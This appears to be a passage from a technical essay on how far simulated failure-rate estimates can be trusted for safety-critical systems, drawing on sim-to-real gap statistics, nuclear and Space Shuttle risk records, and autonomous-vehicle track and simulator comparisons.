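Importance sampling and splitting reduce the computing time needed to estimate how often a system fails in a simulator. With enough computing time, a developer could estimate that rate almost exactly. The real rate may still differ because simulated tyres grip better than real ones, simulated pedestrians never step backwards, or the developer made some situations too common or too rare in the simulation.

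*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts. Two are sampling errors, which shrink as the developer collects more simulated and real runs. The third is the simulator's bias, the gap between the true failure rate in the simulator and the true rate in the world, which extra runs do not reduce. In the paper's worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. These results give only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. An improved simulator passes the check, and 50,000 runs on it give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 points. That margin covers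 only sampling error inside the simulator. The check allowed a disagreement of up to two points, so the real rate could easily be 4.5%, which is also compatible with the 17 near misses on the road.

The check is much weaker for rare failures. Five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly contain no fatal crash, so a simulator that also produces none will agree with them perfectly, even if it models fatal crashes badly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and how well its developers built it.

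### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety calculation provides only P(X | A). Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, there is a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters, and the system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour if it is. Then

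P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is a thousand times the simulated rate, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. If a better controller lowered the simulated rate to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁶.

A 1% chance of a serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

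"Probing the Improbable" sorts errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. As a result, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error can stay hidden if it shows up only under extreme conditions. A bug in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists. A simulator used to study rare failures could easily have errors of the same kind.

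Their main example is the safety case for particle colliders. Physicists had put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which anyone alive to make the argument would observe, however dangerous such collisions were. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous. For the later Large Hadron Collider, one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that level, the chance of disaster depends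 entirely on whether the physics is right.

Ord and colleagues agree that P(not A) and P(X | not A) are very hard to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management often has to use rough and contested expert probabilities anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. Even without exact values, the formula shows what a claim requires. A developer who claims 10⁻⁹ and accepts a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong must explain why the system would fail less than once in 10 million hours even if the simulator is wrong. A flawed estimate can be too high or too low, but if the estimate is 10⁻⁹, the true probability can be lower by at most 10⁻⁹ and could be higher by far more.

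Field exposure can replace one of the guesses with a measurement. After 30,000 hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, whether or not the simulator is right. An assessor who is 99% sure the simulator is right can then claim roughly 10⁻⁶, about 100 times lower than the bound from field exposure alone. To claim 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure. Both claims are only approximate, because they multiply a confidence bound by a probability.

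A second simulator can reduce the doubt. If each of two simulators has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. But independence is a risky assumption, as it was for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. Two teams that use the same crash records, or that both forget about black ice, can produce simulators that are wrong in the same way.

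### The distance between the simulator and the world

A developer could instead try to measure how far the simulator departs from reality. The total variation distance between two probability distributions, as defined in *Test without Trust* (2018), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d = max over events S of |P_real(S) − P_sim(S)|

Failure is one of those events, so

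P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + d

This bound holds for every kind of simulator error, but it can support a claim of rare failure only when d is very small. If the simulated failure rate is 10⁻⁹ and d is 0.001, the bound on the real rate is about 0.001. To support a claim near 10⁻⁹, d has to be about 10⁻⁹ too.

Small errors also add up during a run. If each step of the simulation is within a distance ε of reality, a run of H steps is within Hε, plus any difference in the starting situations. A 60-second drive with ten steps a second has 600 steps, so this bound keeps the whole run within 10⁻⁹ only if the error at each step is below 2 × 10⁻¹². *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) defines the sim-to-real gap with a similar sum that gives later steps less weight.

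The rule of three gives the amount of real data needed to show that d is small. Suppose the world contains a situation of probability δ that the simulator never produces. Then d is at least δ, but the developer needs about 3/δ real runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the situation. Showing that a simulator is within 10⁻⁹ of reality therefore takes at least three billion real runs, as many as testing the system directly.

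Usually it takes far more, because d covers every difference between simulator and world, including those unrelated to safety. To tell whether an unknown distribution over n kinds of situation matches a reference distribution or is at least ε away from it, a developer needs on the order of √n/ε² samples (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021, *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*). For a million kinds of situation and ε = 0.001, that is about a billion samples, ignoring constant factors, while 3,000 trials without failure would directly show a failure rate below 0.001. Such a test may also reject a simulator for a tiny, harmless error. To reliably accept simulators within ε/2 and reject those beyond ε, the developer needs roughly 20 billion samples.

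*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares real and simulated behaviour for N randomly chosen combinations of starting state and control input, and records the largest discrepancy. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a fraction ε of cases have a larger discrepancy. About 300 comparisons are enough to bound the discrepancy in 99% of cases with 95% confidence. The discrepancy in the other 1% could be any size, and failures that happen once in a million runs could all fall within that 1%.

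### Combining real and simulated trials

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety case for a household robot must rely heavily on offline tests, because real-world safety testing is dangerous, slow and expensive. They want statistically rigorous ways to combine many imperfect offline tests with a few real ones. The usual approach is to run some situations both in reality and in the simulator, then use the paired results to correct the simulator's bias.

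Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates. They take n pairs of real and simulated results, plus k extra simulated results, and estimate the real average as

(average real result) − β · (average simulated result in the pairs − average simulated result in the extra runs)

If the pairs happen to contain unusually hard situations, the simulated results in the pairs will also be worse than average, and the second term corrects for this. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

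(σ²/n) · [1 − r² · k/(k + n)]

Here σ² is the variance of the real results and r is the correlation between the real and simulated results in a pair. Even unlimited simulation cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²), which is about 1.3 at r = 0.5, 5 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. The method's basic form takes the average simulated result and adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs, which amounts to setting β to 1. A poor simulator can then make the estimate worse than one from the real trials alone.

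The savings in experiments varied with the correlation:

| Experiment | Correlation r | Effect of adding simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 0.995 | 138 real runs worth about 807 |
| Four-legged robot's error in following speed commands (Luo and colleagues) | 0.07 | Variance down 0.3% |
| Robot arm trained to move one object, tested on many (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
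| Robot arm with a general-purpose model, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| The same arm and model without the hardest position (Badithela and colleagues) | −0.05 | No saving |

The last two rows are the most relevant to rare failures. The simulator could predict that the robot would do badly from the hardest starting position. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the robot succeeded more often, and the simulator could not predict the remaining failures.

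For very rare failures, r itself is hard to measure. If the system fails equally often in the simulator and the world, and rarely in both, r is approximately the share of real failures that also occur in the paired simulation. Measuring that share requires pairs in which the real system failed. At a failure rate of one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 pairs contain no real failure, in which case r can't be calculated. A developer can instead measure the correlation for a continuous quantity, such as the closest distance between cars, but nearly all of those data come from ordinary driving, and the correlation may disappear when a camera fails. Staging dangerous situations on a test track produces more failures, but only in situations that somebody thought to stage. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages, and that validation also requires separate work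 on extreme outcomes and known failure modes.

Even a known correlation of 0.9 would not help much at these rates. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% takes about 100 billion real runs, and the correlation would reduce this to 19 billion. A thousandfold reduction would require a correlation of about 0.9995, so the simulator would have to reproduce all but one in 2,000 real failures.

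Some newer methods give a valid answer however bad the simulator is. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) test each possible failure rate by betting against it. They use a collection of simulators to set the stakes before each real trial, and the trial's outcome settles the bets. When the winnings against a rate reach 20 times the starting money, the method rules that rate out at 95% confidence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the resulting interval but don't lower its confidence level. In their experiments, the intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of other methods.

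But if no real trial fails, even perfect bets give only the rule of three's bound of about 3/n. Each success can multiply the winnings against a failure rate p by at most 1/(1 − p), so they reach 20 when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. No method that is valid for every simulator can do better. Suppose a method always reported a bound well below 3/n after n clean trials. If the true rate lay between that bound and 3/n, a clean record would occur more than 5% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time. To claim less than 3/n, a developer has to assume something about the simulator, and the claim then depends on how likely that assumption is to be false.

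Tangri and Calliess apply the same principle to updates. They train a new controller in simulation, then use importance weights to estimate from the old controller's real records how the new one would behave. They deploy it only if those records show that its average penalty is within a set limit. A worse simulator means more real data is needed but does not weaken the guarantee. In their experiments, the chance of deploying an unsafe controller, over any number of updates, was at most 10%. "Unsafe" means that the average penalty is too high, for example because a robot spends too much time above a speed limit. The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulations.

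### Estimated risks and the accident record

Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common accidents, since it should predict those too. The nuclear industry has enough history for such a check. Its engineers use probabilistic safety assessment, in which they draw trees of the equipment failures and operator errors that could lead to an accident and combine their probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that these assessments typically put the frequency of core damage between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity about ten times lower.

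By 2012, the world's reactors had operated for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had damaged reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident. If core damage occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be between 8% and 19%, so the record is compatible with the top of the range. At 10⁻⁵, the chance would be at most about one in 2,000. Chernobyl and Fukushima also released large amounts of radioactivity. Even at 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the higher estimate for such releases, the chance of two or more would be about 1% at most.

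Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents. The estimates are also for particular plants with light-water reactors, while Chernobyl had a different design. Sornette and colleagues therefore looked at 99 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Events ten times as costly were still about a fifth as frequent. Compared with this record, a well-known risk curve from the 1970s underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the share that turned into very costly accidents did not noticeably change. A fall in the number of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that the remaining ones have become less likely to escalate.

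Estimates are low partly because the assessments usually treat a plant as a single reactor, largely cut off from its surroundings. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that they also can't account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators and affected several reactors at once. More precise failure rates for individual generators would not have corrected a model that treated the generators as independent of the flood.

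The estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further off. In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

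NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated failure rate and 39% at the engineers'. Feynman also cited a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. With early mistakes left out, that record suggested a failure rate of about one in 50 for mature rockets. Feynman thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000.

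## Experiments: simulated driving compared with test tracks

Researchers who work on self-driving cars can run a situation in a simulator and then stage it on a closed track with a real car, which is closer to a direct test of a risk model than anyone can get with reactor accidents. They have also produced the strongest demonstration that importance sampling works on a complicated system. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated a simulated car's crash rate with about 2,000 times fewer runs than naive Monte Carlo needs.

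### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In Feng and colleagues' simulator, the car under test drives among other vehicles. Every tenth of a second, each of those vehicles randomly either changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking, with probabilities that depend on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The team derived these probabilities from large sets of driving records collected by the University of Michigan. They call the resulting traffic the naturalistic driving environment and use it as the original distribution for importance sampling.

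The proposal alters the behaviour of one vehicle at a time. A hand-built measure of danger is used to select the vehicle most able to cause a crash within about a second, and the manoeuvre that would cause it. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre. A run's importance weight is the product of one factor per step. If the network raises the probability of cutting in from 0.0001 to 0.05, the factor is 0.002 when the vehicle cuts in and about 1.05 when it does anything else.

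The network learns when to intervene through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. But almost all driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones, which is why they call the method dense. This removed 99.8% of the time steps in their basic test, on 400 metres of two-lane highway.

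With the trained traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs, compared with 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ runs with the trained traffic, compared with 1.9 × 10⁸ ordinary runs.

Crashes became 20,000 times more common, but the number of runs needed fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had uneven weights. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. The run count also leaves out the training, which used 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic worked about as well on a second driving system without retraining.

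The match between the two methods is good evidence that the weighting works, but the benchmark was not very precise. Feng and colleagues ran 2.34 × 10⁸ ordinary tests, which would produce about 37 crashes at that crash rate. An estimate from that many crashes has a margin of error of about 27% at 90% confidence, and the margin is wider for any single type of crash.

In the on-policy variant of the method, the network generated its own training data. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished traffic underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues explain that a network that stops making a manoeuvre never encounters the crashes that manoeuvre would cause, and that this kind of training can steer the test away from the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. The proposal then has the same defect as the one that missed region B. Feng and colleagues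 corrected this by collecting the training data with an unchanging rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise followed the driving records.

Comparison with the ordinary runs showed that the on-policy estimate was too low. For a car that crashed a thousand times less often, the same check would take about 190 billion runs.

### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as those from the naturalistic driving environment, which is also a simulation. They argue that results in this environment represent safety on the road because it is based on real driving data, but the check compared one simulated crash rate with another, not with observed crashes.

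If the simulated drivers cut in only half as often as real ones, both methods give the same wrong crash rate. Driving records contain few dangerous manoeuvres, so the probabilities that matter most for crashes are estimated from the fewest observations. The study concentrated on the shape of the road and the moving vehicles, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scenario. It left extensions such as weather to later work.

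### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a 4 km highway loop and an urban test track in Michigan, and all the other traffic was virtual.

| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Runs with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
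| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The results in the last two rows are the most striking and need the most careful interpretation. With the full traffic model, the track tests would have needed around 10,000 loops, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues replaced that model with simplified formulas for how cars follow each other and change lanes. The track results therefore estimate the car's crash rate in that simpler traffic. Also, a kind of crash that occurs in 1% of runs with the trained traffic has a 21% chance of never appearing in 156 runs.

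The tests exercised the real car's planning software, steering, brakes and engine, with a radio delay of 33 milliseconds, but not its ability to see other vehicles. The car located itself with a detailed map and high-precision satellite navigation. Feng and colleagues could draw the virtual vehicles into the camera picture, but the driving software received the vehicles' positions directly from the simulator by radio, so a car that often failed to notice a lorry in low sun could have done just as well.

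### A dummy pedestrian

An earlier experiment that included perception appears in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and for how long the pedestrian stopped. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

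About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to stage on the track with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform, and ran each several times.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (two cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (three cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (two cases) | 5 | 0 |

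Simulation was useful for finding failures. It narrowed more than a thousand situations to a few, and in one of these the real car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and then hit it. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track.

The exception was a case in which the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of its three track runs. The other two runs gave 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the simulated figure, so the simulator may have been roughly right about typical behaviour. But a single simulated run could not show how widely the real outcomes would vary. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Some came from the driving software, which behaved differently even when Fremont and colleagues repeated an identical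 simulation.

There were too few runs to estimate rates precisely. If the runs were independent, 5 unsafe runs out of 8 would be compatible with any true rate between about 24% and 91%. One out of 15 gives a 95% upper bound of 28%, and none out of 5 gives an upper bound of 45%. But the runs were repeats of only seven cases, which makes the evidence even weaker. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day making about 25 runs. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 runs, all of them safe, to show that fewer than one in a thousand simulated passes would be unsafe on the track. At the same pace, the crew would need 60 full working days to make them.

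Simulated passes matter more than simulated failures because they are far more common. Suppose 2% of cases fail in simulation, 62.5% of those failures are real, as on the track, and 1% of the simulated passes are unsafe in reality. The simulator then catches real failures in 1.25% of all cases and misses them in 0.98%, which is 44% of all real failures. Five track runs of cases that looked clearly safe in simulation would probably not have detected this, since all five would succeed 95% of the time.

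Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a wrong pass false confidence and a wrong failure a false alarm. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving and want researchers to publish paired results in the form of the table above, with routine cases separated from borderline ones. Such data are scarce, with collision or crash rates appearing in 26 of the studies and pass/fail or disengagement rates in only eight. Most studies tried to narrow the gap, often by making sensor data or traffic more realistic, but they warn that a more realistic picture may not change the car's behaviour.

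### The same test in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than hiring a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a pedestrian warning system supplied to car makers. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm found 400 dangerous situations in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of them in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

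Those totals, 57% and 59%, are close, but the simulators often disagreed about individual situations. When Borg and colleagues reran the PreScan situations in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 of the 229 failures recurred, and 38 situations that had been safe became unsafe. When they reran the Pro-SiVIC situations in PreScan, 212 of the 236 failures recurred, and no safe situation became unsafe.

Many of the differences had nothing to do with the warning system. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 disappeared because the simulated car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. The only pattern common to both simulators was that the system did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. A developer with one simulator would therefore have got a different list of faults from a developer with the other. The experiment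 can't show which simulator was closer to what would happen with a real car, because nobody staged the situations with one.

Borg and colleagues recommended testing in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) followed up this idea by combining two simulators and prioritizing the failures on which they agreed. The combination predicted failures of lane-keeping software better than either simulator alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulation, a digital twin. This result supports using several simulators to find faults, but does not show how often all of them would miss the same real failure.

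In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical car on an 11-metre indoor track with a virtual copy of both. They distorted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity, while three different neural networks drove. The virtual car completed the lap without leaving the road in 88 of its 285 runs, and the physical car did so in 79 of its 285.

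The physical car left the track for good in 191 runs, compared with 152 for the virtual one, but the differences were again larger for some individual networks. With changes in brightness and contrast, one network succeeded in 7 of 15 virtual runs and 1 of 15 physical ones. When Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to mislead the networks, another network failed in 8 of 12 virtual runs and none of 12 physical ones. Training may explain some of these differences, because the virtual and physical cars used separate copies of each network, each trained on images from its own environment.

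### Locating the error

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the possible causes by running the same kind of small car, with the same driving software, through matching obstacle courses in four ways: in the real world, in pure simulation, with the real car responding to simulated sensor data, and with the real car's own sensor data plus virtual obstacles. The experiment tested two driving systems, a neural network that steered from camera images and a system that used lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to find obstacles and then planned a route around them.

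On an easy course nothing failed. On the others, the number of failed runs depended heavily on the method of testing.

| Course and system | Real world | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real sensor data, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder course, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
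| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation predicted failures that did not occur for the camera system on the harder course, and it missed failures that did occur in the unfamiliar room. The samples are small. If the lidar system's true failure rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. A split of 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

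The simulated car also moved inaccurately, travelling 30% too far in a straight-line test and turning left much too tightly. But when Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car and the simulated car both completed all eight runs, so the failures on that course came from perception.

This result is directly relevant to the track tests of Feng and colleagues, whose car was also given the positions of other vehicles instead of having to detect them. In the small-car experiment, giving the car positions removed every failure. The effect may well differ in size for a full-sized car, which has better sensors, and for commercial simulators, which produce better images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco acknowledge both limits but expect similar problems to remain.

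### Artificial rain

A test track is a stand-in for the road, and weather is one of the hardest things to reproduce there. Several sites spray water from nozzles to test how well sensors work in rain, and engineers usually describe the conditions by the rainfall setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project showing that the setting can be far from the actual rainfall. At the CARISSMA site, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At the PAVIN site, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h.

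Artificial rain may deliver the correct amount of water but in drops that differ from those in real rain. Lidar beams scatter off raindrops, so the number, size and speed of the drops affect what the sensor detects. In an earlier experiment by Montalban and colleagues, the number of laser points returned from a target fell as the artificial rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. They attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern.

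Xia and colleagues measured drops at 45 points in an artificial rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared them with about 10,000 samples of real rain. Even at a single setting, the rain varied from place to place, so they evaluated whole paths through the field. For each path, they calculated the real rainfall it best represented and a realism score, where 1 is a perfect match. They also checked the lidar's response against 728 samples recorded in real rain. Their two preferred paths represented rainfall of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm per hour, with realism scores of only 0.43 and 0.46. The narrow margins apply only to the amount of rain. Nobody has yet worked out how much rain with a realism score of 0.43 could change the rate at which a car overlooks a pedestrian.

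Errors in the rainfall setting cause errors in the estimated failure rate. A developer might multiply the frequency of 50 mm rain in weather records by the failure probability measured at CARISSMA's 50 mm setting. But the car would have driven through only about 31 mm, so the estimate is too low if failures increase with rainfall.

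## Scenario libraries and the road record of robotaxis

The rain estimate multiplies how often a situation occurs by how often the car fails in it. With a scenario library, a developer repeats that calculation for every kind of situation they can list. Robotaxis offer an unusual chance to check such estimates, because Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has published both simulated crash tests and a long record of real driving.

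### From a list of situations to a crash rate

Crash records are the obvious place to start a library because they show how human drivers crash. Logs of ordinary driving add near misses that never reached a police report. Engineers also check each part of the system for possible failures, because a self-driving car may fail in ways that no human driver would. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, describe Waymo's main library as thousands of situations in which the car would probably have to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo took them from driving studies, crash databases and its own road tests.

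An entry in a scenario library usually begins as a type of situation, such as an oncoming car that turns left across the robotaxi's path. The developer gives each variable, such as the other car's speed or the size of the gap, a range of values. A program picks combinations from those ranges and runs them in the simulator. To estimate how often the robotaxi crashes in that type of situation, the program has to pick combinations at random from realistic distributions instead of searching for the hardest ones.

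The developer also needs to know how often each type occurs. Scanlon and colleagues trace the usual approach to Najm and daSilva, who separated exposure to conflicts from success at avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun:

crashes per mile = Σ (conflicts of type i per mile) × (probability of a crash in a conflict of type i)

With invented figures for a library of three types, the calculation looks like this:

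| Situation | Conflicts per million miles | Crash probability in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 222 | | 0.16 |

If the developer runs 1,000 tests of each type, about 52 of the 3,000 end in a crash, a pass rate of 98.3%. Adding 10,000 easy braking tests would raise the pass rate to 99.6% but leave the crash rate at 0.16 per million miles. Readers can therefore infer very little about risk from a pass rate unless they also know how often each type of situation occurs on the road.

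It is also hard to show by testing that common situations carry little crash risk. A thousand braking tests would most likely produce no crash, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.003 on the crash probability. At 200 conflicts per million miles, that bound allows 0.6 crashes per million miles, nearly four times the total in the table. Errors in the frequencies matter just as much. If pedestrians step out six times per million miles instead of twice, the total rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

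Programs that generate crashes tend to produce too many of some kinds, which makes it difficult to get the mix of situations right. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two existing generators with reconstructed crashes. The other vehicles in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating until impact, whereas drivers in real crashes usually braked first. Peng and colleagues built a generator that uses the timing of real crashes and follows crash-type statistics from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Of the three generators, theirs came closest to the real mix of crash types. However, the statistics cover crashes between human drivers, and a robotaxi fleet may have a different mix.

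The mix also varies by place. Scanlon and colleagues found that turning and crossing collisions make up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, than in the rest of the Phoenix area. National records give the wrong weights for Chandler, even though they contain plenty of fatal crashes. Chandler's own records give better weights but include only 107 fatal crashes in ten years.

### Standards for scenarios and simulators

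ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for testing automated driving on motorways and similar roads, groups critical situations by whether the difficulty lies in perception, in the behaviour of other traffic, or in control of the vehicle, as on a slippery surface. Under the standard, the car should avoid crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. This is a sensible test of competence, but it leaves out the most unusual cases by design. If a developer sets its test ranges wide enough to cover 99.9% of the cut-ins in its driving data, one in a thousand remains untested, and a large fleet would meet such cases regularly.

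The United Nations body for vehicle regulation adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, to write a safety case, and to keep monitoring the vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a session in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance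 metric.

Manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reported. European Union rules from 2022 give an idea of what this involves. They require the manufacturer to explain what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the car will drive.

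Such checks can catch a carelessly built simulator, but they can't catch an error that matters only in failures too rare to appear in the measured data. The UN rules address this partly through monitoring, which can reveal a wrong estimate only after the cars are on the road.

### Situations missing from the library

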